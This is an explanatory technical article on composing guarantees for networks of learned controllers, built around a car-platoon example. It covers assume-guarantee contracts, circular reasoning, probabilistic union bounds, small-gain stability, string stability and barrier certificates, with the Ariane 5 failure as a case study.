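# Building reliable networks of AI controllers from parts that are only locally competent

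## Controllers, networks and what a guarantee is

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and repeatedly chooses actions that affect a physical process. Thermostats and car cruise controls are examples. Engineers traditionally wrote a controller's rule by hand. A learned controller gets its behaviour at least partly from training. It usually contains a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which an optimisation program tunes on recorded data or in simulation. Learned controllers now work in cars, aircraft, power grids and factories, often alongside other controllers that affect them. Engineers who combine them want a system-level guarantee, which is a statement of how the whole network behaves, with its assumptions and, where it is statistical, its probability and confidence. They usually start with evidence about each part, which is weaker.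 The central problem is to determine when guarantees on the parts combine into a guarantee on the whole.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unsolved problem. The causes it lists include unpredictable surroundings, components whose inner workings engineers cannot inspect, and groups of robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves.

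### A convoy of cars

Cars that follow one another under automatic control are a convenient example. Shaham and Padır (2024), in *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon*, trace the theory to a three-vehicle analysis from the 1960s. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that in November 2022 researchers ran learned controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville to smooth the traffic.

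Suppose that five cars drive in one lane, numbered from the front. Car 1 sets the pace, and each of the other four has a learned spacing controller. Ten times a second, the controller sets an acceleration based on the car's own speed, the gap to the car in front and the rate at which that gap is changing. Its target gap is 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, which makes 52 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, call this kind of rule, a constant time gap, the industry standard for cooperative cruise control. The manufacturer vouches for the controller at speeds up to 35 metres per second, at gaps between 10 and 150 metres, and with errors of up to half a metre in the measured gap.

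Real designs differ mainly in the controller's inputs. Shaham and Padır's controller receives only two numbers, the error in the gap and the relative speed. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a cruise controller on recorded drives from Interstate 24. Their controller also receives information about traffic further down the road.

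Each follower forms a closed loop, in which a controller acts on a physical process and receives the response through sensors. The controller compares the measured gap with the target and commands the brakes or the motor. This changes the car's speed and therefore the gap, which the radar measures again a tenth of a second later. In a column in Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that every controller needs a model of the state of the process, and that when a controller causes an accident, the most common reason is that this model was wrong. For example, if car 3's radar loses car 2 on a bend, the controller's model becomes that of an empty road, for which accelerating is the right response.

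The loop also means that nobody can judge an action by its immediate result. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit anything but is already travelling too fast for its brakes to prevent a collision. The convoy can reach such a state even when the speeds and the gap are all within the manufacturer's ranges. Suppose car 3 is travelling at 30 metres per second when another car merges in front of it at 15, and neither can brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. A car at speed v with maximum braking a needs v²/2a metres to stop, which is 90 metres for car 3 and 22.5 for the merging car. If both brake fully at the same instant, the gap shrinks by 67.5 metres, so the target gap of 52 metres is too short.

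Barkai and colleagues state the general condition. With v the follower's speed, u the speed of the car in front and d the smallest gap that anyone will accept, the pair is in a safe state when

gap ≥ d + max(0, (v² − u²)/2a).

With d at 2 metres, car 3 needs a gap of 69.5 metres, and since the radar may overstate the gap by half a metre, it needs a reading of 70. The conditions on the convoy's controllers therefore have to relate speed to gap, because a separate range for each is not enough. From here on, they include this inequality.

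### How the cars affect one another

Controllers form a network when the behaviour of one changes what happens to another. The most visible way this happens is through messages. Car 2 can radio its acceleration to car 3, which then starts to brake before the gap has visibly closed. In some designs, each car sends its whole planned path to the car behind. However, a late, lost or wrong message gives the receiving controller a wrong input.

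Cars that exchange no messages still share a physical process, even if competing firms built them and shared no code. When car 2 brakes, the gap behind it shrinks, car 3 brakes in response, and the disturbance travels on to cars 4 and 5, possibly growing as it goes.

The cars may also share a radar model, a satellite positioning signal, a training set or a software update. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts time signals, communication links, power sources and cooling air as infrastructure on which a system depends. It also treats every modification of a system in service as development, which can introduce faults just as the original design could. One update can alter all four followers overnight. The effect of sharing is hard to see in normal driving because it appears only when a common weakness shows up in several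 cars at once. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and it is the main threat to redundancy, the practice of fitting spare copies of a part.

### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failure, error and fault, words that everyday English uses almost interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers, as a user would perceive it, departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

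Suppose a mechanic fits the radar of car 3 at a slight angle. The crooked radar is a fault, and it stays dormant while the road ahead is empty. When car 2 comes into range, the controller stores a gap of 60 metres, but the true gap is 52. That stored number is an error. If the controller then closes up by 8 metres, the car follows too closely, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system and so never cause a failure. A second sensor or the next good reading might have corrected this one.

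The sequence also continues beyond car 3. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, presents it as a chain in which a failure causes a further fault. Car 3's failure is a fault in one component of the convoy, and whether the convoy fails depends on how cars 4 and 5 respond. Engineers in this field spend much of their effort trying to break the chain at one of its links.

Learned controllers make the fault harder to find. The network in car 3 may run on sound hardware and compute the function that training produced, yet the car may still brake too late behind a motorcycle because the training data contained few motorcycles. The fault is then in the data or the training procedure, and inspecting the code will not reveal it.

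### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service", meaning that a component keeps doing its specified job, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A car that can't leave the garage is safe but unreliable. Leveson uses a gun to show that something can be reliable but unsafe, since it fires just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert.

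The first Ariane 5 rocket is an engineering example. It broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its design, especially its software, was almost the same as Ariane 4's. One routine was useful only before lift-off but kept running in flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a number in that routine became too large for the 16-bit integer the software tried to convert it to. The unit responded as its specification required for any such exception, by reporting the failure, storing the circumstances and shutting down its processor. The backup unit, running identical software, had done the same a fraction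 of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The Board wrote that the unit's supplier was only following the specification given to it, but it blamed errors in the unit's design as well as in its specification. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so measuring how reliably the unit met its specification would have given no warning. The same type of unit had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure.

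### Proved, estimated and assumed

When an engineer claims that the convoy keeps its distance, the claim may rest on a proof, on tests or on somebody else's word.

A proof about a controller applies to a mathematical model, and its statement must specify the conditions it covers. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a cruise-control task from a 2025 verification competition. A car with a small neural controller starts 79 to 100 metres behind another. It travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the car in front at 32 to 32.2, and neither is accelerating. The car in front then brakes under a fixed command. The property to prove is that the gap stays at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed at each of 50 time steps of 0.1 seconds, with no outside disturbance. A proof would cover the infinitely many starting points in those ranges, which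 no set of test drives could do, but it would not cover anything after five seconds, disturbances such as wind, or a starting speed of 29 metres per second.

A prover commonly starts from the set of all permitted states and computes a region that is certain to contain every state the car could reach after one step, then repeats this for each later step. Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe up to a given time if none of the regions up to then contains an unsafe state. If the regions stop growing, the certificate holds for all time. The regions are deliberately too large, so they may contain an unsafe state that the car could never reach. A failed proof therefore does not show that the controller is dangerous. For sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can determine in every case whether an unsafe state is reachable.

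The weakness of the guarantee is that the model may not match the car. The inequality for the convoy assumes that both cars brake at the same instant. A controller that acts ten times a second may respond a tenth of a second late, and in that time a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres, more than the whole 2-metre margin. In their argument for a full convoy, Barkai and colleagues assume identical vehicles with the same braking limits, near-instant response to commands, perfect communication, and followers already at their target gaps when the newcomer merges. A guarantee can also depend on the number of cars. Shaham and Padır's stability proof, for example, was computed for three cars and does not automatically extend to a fourth.

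Tests support statistical claims. If the convoy completes 3,000 independent drives without a collision, an engineer may conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a collision is below about one in 1,000 per drive. These drives test the whole car, including everything that a model would omit. But the conclusion applies only to drives drawn in the same way as the test drives, with the same software, so a single update puts it in doubt. Leveson has a more basic objection, which is that tests only compare software with its requirements. Among the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined, she recalls none in which the requirements were right and the code was wrong. She makes the same complaint about formal proof, which can only show that two formal descriptions agree. Her evidence is her own casework, but the Ariane report fits it well.

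An assumed guarantee comes from a supplier or from earlier use. The convoy's half-metre limit on radar error is probably one. Ariane 5's engineers used software substitutes for the real inertial units in their closed-loop simulations, partly because they considered the units fully qualified on their own. The Board accepted their technical reasons but still judged the decision risky. It also noted that the unit's specification listed none of the operating limits that followed from its design, and argued that suppliers of critical equipment should have to declare such limits.

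In practice the three mix. A proof about the convoy may take the radar's error limit from a data sheet, and the radar maker may have estimated that limit from tests in dry weather. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a wet road only if the limit also holds there, which nobody has tested.

### What a locally competent controller offers

A locally competent controller performs acceptably while certain conditions on its inputs, its surroundings and the other components hold, but its performance is not guaranteed outside them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) mentions sensor quality, limits on delay and the system's intended operating domain as assumptions of this kind. The convoy's controllers are locally competent, and so was the inertial unit of Ariane 4, although nobody had written down its conditions.

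A good test score does not establish that the conditions will hold, because the other controllers in the network partly determine them. A score is an average over a distribution D of test situations. The situations car 3 meets depend on how car 2 drives and on how car 3 itself drove a moment earlier. The relevant distribution is therefore D(π₁, …, π₅), where π₁ to π₅ are the driving behaviours of the five cars. Retraining car 2 changes this distribution even if car 3's controller stays the same.

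Suppose car 3 passed its tests behind drivers who brake smoothly, and an update then makes car 2 brake in short, hard pulses. Some of the new situations may fall outside the stated conditions, where the test score does not apply, but even those within the conditions may do damage. If car 3 mishandles one test situation in 1,000, it scores 99.9 per cent. But if that situation is a pulse of hard braking, car 3 now meets it every time car 2 slows down. Zheng and colleagues therefore deny that strong benchmark results for one model show that the integrated system behaves correctly.

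Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Leveson holds that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be inferred from showing that each component is safe in isolation. Zheng and colleagues still want to build assurance up from the parts, using contracts that state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The two positions are closer than they sound, because engineers who use contracts also consider each component in relation to its surroundings. The remaining disagreement is over whether engineers can write down and check all the assumptions that matter in a system that keeps changing.

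### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on that point comes in several kinds, which differ in what they could establish about the convoy even if everything went well.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Derive a property of the whole from properties of the cars and their connections | Every convoy that meets the assumptions has the property |
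| Computer-checked proof | Have a program cover all permitted states of a model that includes the trained network | No permitted start leads to a collision in the model |
| Simulation and statistical testing | Sample many drives and count the failures | An upper limit on the failure rate, with a confidence, for drives like those sampled |
| Controlled experiment | Vary one factor, such as the training data, and hold the rest fixed | Whether that factor changes how often cars fail, or fail together |
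| Fault injection | Break a sensor or corrupt a message on purpose | Whether the damage from that fault stays inside one car |
| Trials | Run real vehicles with protective devices such as backup controllers | Whether the protection works on real hardware in the conditions tried |
| Failures in service | Reconstruct accidents and outages | That a given route to failure exists, though seldom how common it is |
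| Structured judgement | Set out hazards, claims and evidence for reviewers to challenge | Whether the argument hangs together, and which assumptions lack support |

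## Theory: deducing system guarantees from component contracts

Programmers have long specified a procedure with one condition that must hold before it runs and another that holds afterwards. Misra and Chandy (1981) extended this idea to networks in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*. They specified each process by a pair of assertions and applied rules of inference to those pairs to prove properties of the network. Their processes affected one another only through messages, but cars in a convoy also affect one another through the road. Later theories therefore describe components by how they behave over time, regardless of what connects them. In these theories, the pair of assertions is the component's contract.

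### Contracts, refinement and composition

A behaviour is a complete record of the relevant quantities over time, such as the position, speed and braking of every car at each tenth of a second. A contract C = (A, G) consists of two sets of behaviours: those in which the assumption holds, A, and those in which the guarantee holds, G. Let M be the set of behaviours that are possible with a given component. The component satisfies the contract when

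M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Every possible behaviour that meets the assumption must also meet the guarantee. The contract places no limit on the component when the assumption fails, so an equivalent condition is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. Theorists usually replace G with G ∪ ¬A, a step they call saturation, because it shortens the other definitions without changing which components satisfy the contract. The formulas below assume saturation. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) develops the algebra in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof, so there is little reason to doubt the algebra itself.

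A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) when

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G.

A contract C′ refines a contract C if it assumes less and guarantees more, so any component that satisfies C′ also satisfies C. Suppose car 3's contract assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and guarantees a gap of at least 2 metres. A new controller that tolerates braking of up to 6 m/s² and keeps a gap of at least 3 metres has a contract that refines the old one. A controller that keeps the 3-metre gap but tolerates only 4 m/s² does not, because the old 2-metre guarantee could fail when the car in front brakes at between 4 and 5 m/s².

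The composition of two contracts describes the connected pair:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

Both guarantees have to hold. Requiring A₁ ∩ A₂ alone as the assumption would mean that the outside world had to supply everything either component needs, even when the other component could supply it. The extra set contains the behaviours that cannot occur while both components keep their contracts, so the outside world does not have to prevent them.

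Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, state the two facts that make these definitions useful. If each component satisfies its own contract, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract. If an engineer refines each component's contract, the new composition refines the old one. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, treat this as the central aim of the theory, since it lets suppliers develop components separately and still connect them safely.

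### Two cars braking

Suppose cars 2 and 3 are travelling at 30 metres per second with a gap of 52 metres, and neither can brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. Their contracts are as follows.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | Car 1 never slows by more than 5 m/s² | Car 2 never slows by more than 5 m/s² |
| Car 3 | Car 2 never slows by more than 5 m/s² | The gap to car 2 never falls below 2 m |

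If car 2 brakes fully, it stops in 90 metres. Car 3 responds a tenth of a second later and needs 93 metres, so the gap between them shrinks from 52 metres to 49. But if car 2 hits car 1 and stops instantly, car 3 still needs 93 metres and has only 52. We therefore can't rely on car 3's contract until somebody shows that its assumption holds.

Car 2's contract supplies the missing step. As long as car 1 never slows by more than 5, car 2 can avoid hitting it, and car 2's brakes alone cannot exceed that limit. Car 2 therefore guarantees that it never slows by more than 5, which is what car 3 assumes, so the gap between them stays at 2 metres or more. Logicians say that the guarantee discharges the assumption. The guarantee can be stronger than the assumption, because only G₂ ⊆ A₃ is required. For example, car 2 could guarantee that it never slows by more than 4.

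The formulas give the same result. The target is the contract (A₂, G₃), under which the gap never falls below 2 metres if car 1 never slows by more than 5. For any behaviour in A₂, if both cars keep their contracts, car 2's guarantee holds, which makes A₃ true, so the behaviour lies in A₂ ∩ A₃. If either car breaks its contract, the behaviour lies in the extra set. The composed assumption therefore includes all of A₂. The gap is also at least 2 metres whenever A₂ holds and both cars keep their contracts, so the composition refines the target.

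If car 3 also guarantees the braking limit, the argument extends to car 4 and then to car 5. The whole convoy then depends on one assumption about car 1, and nobody has to analyse all five cars together. Whether this saving justifies the effort of writing general contracts depends on the system. When Abadi and Lamport published *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), they had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples, and they saw no need for a general contract when a component's specification is used to verify only one particular system. Lamport later wrote an essay titled *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. The case for general contracts is stronger when a supplier sells one controller to several manufacturers without knowing what will drive in front of it.

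### Guarantees that depend on each other

In the convoy above, every assumption is about the car ahead. Suppose instead that car 2 has stronger brakes, capable of 8 metres per second squared. Its software limits braking to 5 unless the car is hit from behind, in which case it brakes as hard as it can. Car 2 can now guarantee the limit of 5 only if car 3 does not hit it, and car 3 guarantees not to hit car 2 only if car 2 keeps to that limit.

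Abadi and Plotkin (1993) point out in *A Logical View of Composition* that it is unsound in general to conclude that both guarantees hold because each satisfies the other's assumption. If car 2 brakes at 8 and car 3 hits it, both assumptions are false, so both cars have kept their contracts despite the crash.

In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) study contracts that are plain conditional statements about whole behaviours. They prove that, in their setting, the local contracts yield the network's specification if and only if each component's guarantee implies what its neighbours assume about it and the graph of assumptions contains no cycle. Given a cycle, they construct a behaviour in which every component on it breaks the next one's assumption, which releases all of them from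 their guarantees.

An engineer can remove the circle by giving cars 2 and 3 one joint contract, but must then analyse them together. Kanno and colleagues show that grouping can also create circles. Suppose a radio link connects cars 2 and 5, and one supplier offers a joint contract for that pair while another offers one for cars 3 and 4. Car 3 relies on car 2, and car 5 relies on car 4, so the two suppliers depend on each other even though the individual cars have no circular dependence. If car 4 brakes too hard, the joint contract for cars 2 and 5 releases both cars from their guarantees, which in turn releases the supplier of cars 3 and 4 from its own.

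The alternative is to use the order of events. Abadi and Lamport strengthen the contract so that, for every n, if the assumption holds through step n, the guarantee holds through step n + 1. They argue that a component loses no useful freedom, because to break its guarantee first and still satisfy the weaker contract, it would have to predict that the assumption was about to fail.

Both cars meet the stronger condition because neither responds instantly. The gap at step n + 1 depends on how the cars braked up to step n. Car 2's software sets its braking at step n + 1 from sensor readings up to step n, so a blow at step n + 1 cannot yet have triggered emergency braking. Provided that car 1 keeps to its limit, the proof is an induction over time steps:

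1. At step 0 the gap is 52 metres and neither car is braking, so both guarantees hold.
2. Suppose both guarantees hold through step n. Car 2 has then kept to the limit through step n, so car 3 keeps the gap through step n + 1. Car 3 has not hit car 2 through step n, so car 2 keeps to the limit through step n + 1.
3. Both guarantees therefore hold through step n + 1, and by repetition at every step.

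For a crash to happen, some car would have to be the first to break its contract, and it would have to do so while its own assumption still held. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they know of that handles circular assumptions in this way. For networks that communicate by messages, *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses induction on the number of messages sent.

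The argument requires controllers that keep their guarantees for the extra step. Kanno and colleagues know of no method that constructs such controllers for every requirement expressible in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The guarantees must also be as tight as the assumptions they need to satisfy. If each car's guarantee allowed it to brake up to 10 per cent harder than the other, the limit on braking could grow at every step. Engineers would then need gain conditions, which bound how much a component enlarges a disturbance.

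### Waiting for ever

The induction works for safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens and can fail only at a particular instant, but not for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

Abadi and Lamport demonstrate the difference with two small programs. One repeatedly sets a variable c to the value of d, the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c, and both variables start at 0. Each program guarantees that its variable always equals 0 if the other's does, and both variables do stay at 0. Each program also guarantees that its variable eventually equals 1 if the other's does, but the conclusion that c and d eventually equal 1 is false because both stay at 0.

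Two cars at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge can fail in the same way. Each controller waits until it sees the other car move, then moves its own. Each satisfies the contract "this car eventually moves if the other eventually moves", but both cars wait for ever. The induction doesn't apply because neither car breaks its guarantee at any particular step, since a waiting car could still move later.

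Misra and colleagues prove liveness with techniques like those used to prove that a program terminates, which typically involve finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. Another remedy is a deadline, such as a requirement that each car move within 50 steps if the other does. This is a safety property because a car can miss the deadline only at a definite step. At step 49 the other car has not yet missed its deadline, so Abadi and Lamport's rule requires this car to move by step 50 whatever the other does. A controller that only waits now breaks its own contract, and an engineer can discover this by testing one car. But a deadline alone could send both cars onto the bridge together, so they still need a rule about who goes first.

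### Contracts that hold with a probability

Engineers can seldom show that a learned controller always satisfies its contract. Suppose instead that two contracts hold in a random run of the network with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They fail with probabilities 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. The probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of these, since the sum counts the runs in which both fail twice. Hence

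P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is the union bound. It does not require the failures to be independent, which is useful for cars that share training data or weather. Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, prove the rule for composed contracts, with both probabilities measured on the same distribution of runs. For n components the bound is 1 minus the sum of all the failure probabilities. If each contract holds with probability 0.999, the results are:

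| Number of components | Union bound | Failures independent | All fail in the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.999 |

With 100 components, independence hardly improves the result. With 1,000, the union bound's guarantee falls to zero, while independence would still give 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The bound of zero is attainable. If there are 1,000 equally likely situations and each component fails in a different one, every run contains a failure. Coincident failures help a network that needs all its components, because they spoil fewer runs. But spare copies of a part protect the network only if they do not all fail together.

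To guarantee a success probability of 0.999 for a system of 1,000 components through the union bound, an engineer would need an average success probability of 0.999999 per component. Showing this by testing would take about three million faultless drives for each component, by the same rule under which 3,000 drives without a collision give an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the collision probability.

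Delahaye and Caillaud obtain the product p₁p₂ when the two contracts have separate and independent random inputs, a condition that two cars on the same wet road do not meet.

### What breaks composition

In the simplest failure, an assumption has no matching guarantee. If car 2's supplier publishes no braking limit, car 3's assumption about that limit remains in the composed contract, where an engineer can see it. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that computes such compositions, so engineers don't have to track unmatched assumptions by hand. The problem was harder to see on Ariane 5. The inertial unit's specification did not list the operating limits that its design imposed, so no calculation could have shown that a guarantee was missing.

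Composition also fails when components interact in a way that no contract covers. Abadi and Lamport mention a digital circuit whose inputs should be 0 or 1 but which receives a voltage halfway between them, and may then give an output outside its intended range. A model with only the values 0 and 1 cannot represent this. In the convoy, car 2 might carry a rear-facing radar that interferes with car 3's forward-facing one. If the maker of car 3's radar established its half-metre error limit with no other radar on the test track, neither car's contract covers the interference. The deduction that the gap stays above 2 metres is still valid, but car 3 may be using a wrong measurement of the gap.

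A measured probability does not carry over when the connected system produces a different mix of inputs from the tests, as with the update that makes car 2 brake in hard pulses. Suppose one in 500 of the supplier's test drives contained such a pulse, and car 3 broke its contract on half of those drives and on no others, so the contract held with probability 0.999. If one drive in five contains a pulse after the update, that probability falls to 0.9. The union bound is still correct, but using the supplier's 0.999 in it gives a wrong answer. If connecting the components makes no situation more than k times as frequent as in the tests, failures become at most k times as frequent. In this example k is 100. Engineers can rarely find k without observing the connected system.

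Another, less obvious problem is that a contract holds, by definition, in every run in which its assumption fails. Suppose the assumption held on only one test drive in 100, and car 3 broke its guarantee on half of those. The supplier could truthfully report that the contract held on 99.5 per cent of drives. But if car 3 followed a car that always met the assumption, it would break its guarantee on half of its drives.

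Delahaye and Caillaud handle the change of inputs by leaving some compositions undefined. If car 3's contract specifies a probability distribution for an input that car 2 controls, the two contracts do not compose. To compose them, an engineer has to remove that distribution from car 3's contract and show that the guarantee holds with the required probability whatever values car 2 sends. This is safe, but it loses much of what made the statistical claim easy to establish.

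### Whether contracts expose the gaps

Benveniste and colleagues would reply that these are reasons to use contracts. They trace many failures between manufacturers and suppliers to missing information about failure modes, operating conditions and interference through shared resources. They argue that requiring engineers to write down their assumptions exposes incompatibilities that would otherwise appear only when the parts are put together. They cite a 2008 market survey in which integration, testing and verification was the most delayed phase of design in the car industry, with 63 per cent of tasks late. They also report that industrial partners in the SPEEDS research project said contracts had substantially improved their requirements. Neither the survey nor the partners' assessment compares projects that used contracts with similar projects that did not.

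In a more direct example, Abadi and Lamport tried to prove that two queues connected end to end behave as one longer queue. The obvious statement of this was false in their notation, because the separate specifications allowed one queue to accept an item at the same instant as the other released one, and the specification of the longer queue did not. They had to add an explicit assumption that outputs of different components never change simultaneously. Attempting the proof exposed an interaction that is easy to miss when reading either specification alone.

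It did so because the outputs of both queues were variables in the model. The same method would not reveal the radar interference, because no variable represents it. An engineer could add the assumption that nothing else affects car 3's radar, but no guarantee about braking or distance would discharge that assumption. Somebody would have to examine the cars and think of radar interference, which is the kind of work that Leveson wants done on the whole system.

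Zheng and colleagues treat contracts for learned controllers as documentation of assumptions and intended properties, not as formal guarantees in themselves. Every deduction above relies on car 3's network satisfying its contract, and the evidence for that has to come from a proof about the network or from tests. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that a component report a degraded or unknown status when its assumptions fail in operation. Car 3 could then warn the others that its radar readings had become inconsistent, provided its designers had listed consistent readings as an assumption and given it a way to check them.

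## Theory: controllers that disturb one another through feedback

The contracts for the braking cars set fixed limits, which each car either keeps or breaks. The contracts do not describe how a small disturbance changes as it passes from one controller to another and back. Control theorists study this by measuring how much each component amplifies or shrinks its input.

### Stable alone, unstable together

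Suppose car 2's controller also watches the car behind and speeds up slightly when car 3 does, to avoid being hit. Let x be the amount by which car 2 exceeds the convoy's cruising speed, and y the same for car 3. Every tenth of a second the two deviations change as follows:

new x = 0.5x + 0.6y

new y = 0.5y + 0.6x.

If car 3 holds the cruising speed, y is 0 and car 2's deviation halves at every step. The same is true of car 3 when car 2 holds its speed. Each supplier could therefore test its own car with a steady partner and truthfully report that the car is stable. But if both cars are 1 metre per second too fast, each speeds up because the other does. Both deviations become 1.1, then 1.21, and after 25 steps they are almost 11 metres per second, even though neither controller is faulty.

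### Gain and the small-gain condition

A component is input-to-state stable if its deviation x after k steps satisfies

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + g · max|w|,

where w is the disturbance it receives and β is a term that depends on the starting deviation and fades to zero with time. The number g is the component's gain. (In the general theory, g can be a function of the size of the disturbance.) If car 2 multiplies y by 0.4 instead of 0.6, its gain is 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.8, because half of each past disturbance survives every step. A supplier can work this out without knowing anything about car 3.

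Suppose the gains of cars 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.9, and let X and Y be their largest deviations in the long run. Then X ≤ 0.8Y and Y ≤ 0.9X, so X ≤ 0.72X. Substituting one input-to-state bound into the other shows that X is finite, so X must be zero. Y is then zero too, and both cars return to cruising speed. If gusts of wind add at most d to car 2's deviation, then X ≤ 0.72X + d, so X is at most d/0.28, or about 3.6d.

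This is the small-gain condition. The loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. With gains of 1.2 and 0.9 the product is 1.08, and X ≤ 1.08X is true of every X, so the inequality doesn't show whether the loop is stable. The table shows both possible outcomes, stable and unstable. In its last row, car 2 slows down when car 3 is too fast, to keep the pair's average speed down.

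| Car 2 multiplies y by | Car 3 multiplies x by | Gains | Product | Long-run change in deviations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.72 | Shrink by about 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.08 | Grow by about 2% |
| −0.6 | 0.45 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.08 | Shrink by about 28% |

A gain measures how strongly a car responds but not in which direction, so the condition has to allow for the worst direction. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a network that fails it can still work well.

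### Growth along a convoy

If each car watches only the car ahead, there is no loop, and a convoy of any fixed length is stable as long as each car is. Disturbances can still grow along it. If each follower enlarges a change of speed by 5 per cent, the change grows by a factor of 1.05⁴, or about 1.2, after four followers, which is easy to miss in a test of five cars. After 50 followers the factor is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. A dip of 3 metres per second at the front would grow to more than 30 metres per second, so a car somewhere in the convoy has to stop. A convoy is string stable if disturbances do not grow in this way.

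Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, formalise this by requiring one bound for every length of convoy. With xᵢ the deviation of car i and dᵢ the outside disturbance acting on it,

max|xᵢ(k)| ≤ β(max|xᵢ(0)|, k) + μ(max|dᵢ|),

where the maxima run over all the cars, and β and μ do not depend on how many there are. Steady growth of 5 per cent per car violates this because no fixed μ can cover every length. The definition does allow a disturbance to grow over the first few cars, provided that the growth has a limit.

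### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

With a Lyapunov function, we can show that a network settles at its target state without calculating every trajectory, which is usually impossible. The function assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory, much as friction reduces the energy of a pendulum. For car 2 with a steady partner, V = |x| works because it halves at every step.

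A Lyapunov function shows that the cars settle down, but not that they avoid hitting each other first. For that, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function B with thresholds γ ≤ δ < η that meets three conditions:

- B is at most γ at every permitted starting state.
- B is at least η at every unsafe state.
- If B is at most δ now, it is at most δ after the next step.

By induction, no trajectory from a permitted start reaches an unsafe state. The convoy's braking condition works the same way. Let B be the required gap, d + max(0, (v² − u²)/2a), minus the actual gap. Suppose both cars brake fully from the moment B reaches zero. While the follower is faster, the required gap and the actual gap both shrink at the rate v − u, so B stays at zero. If the car ahead brakes less hard, B falls. The argument fails if the follower brakes late.

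Zhou and colleagues' theorem shows how local Lyapunov functions combine. Each car has its own function Vᵢ, which must satisfy

new Vᵢ ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum covers the car itself and its neighbours, and each car's coefficients γᵢⱼ add up to at most 1 − ε. The function for the whole network is V, the largest of the Vᵢ. No Vⱼ exceeds V, so the new V is at most (1 − ε)V + ψd, where d is the largest disturbance. Repeating this k times gives

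V(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏV(0) + ψd/ε,

which does not contain the number of cars.

For the pair in the first row of the table, the coefficients add up to 0.9 and 0.95, so ε is 0.05. If a disturbance of up to d can reach both cars at every step, the theorem bounds their long-run deviations by 20d. The true worst case is about 13.6d, so the bound is about 50% larger than necessary.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) connects this to contracts. Its scheme adds a set of safe states to each component's contract. From a safe state, any input that meets the assumption must lead to another safe state, and every safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee. As usual, the connections are valid if the components' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world together imply each component's assumption. The scheme allows loops,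 as Abadi and Lamport's rule does, because inputs affect only the next state.

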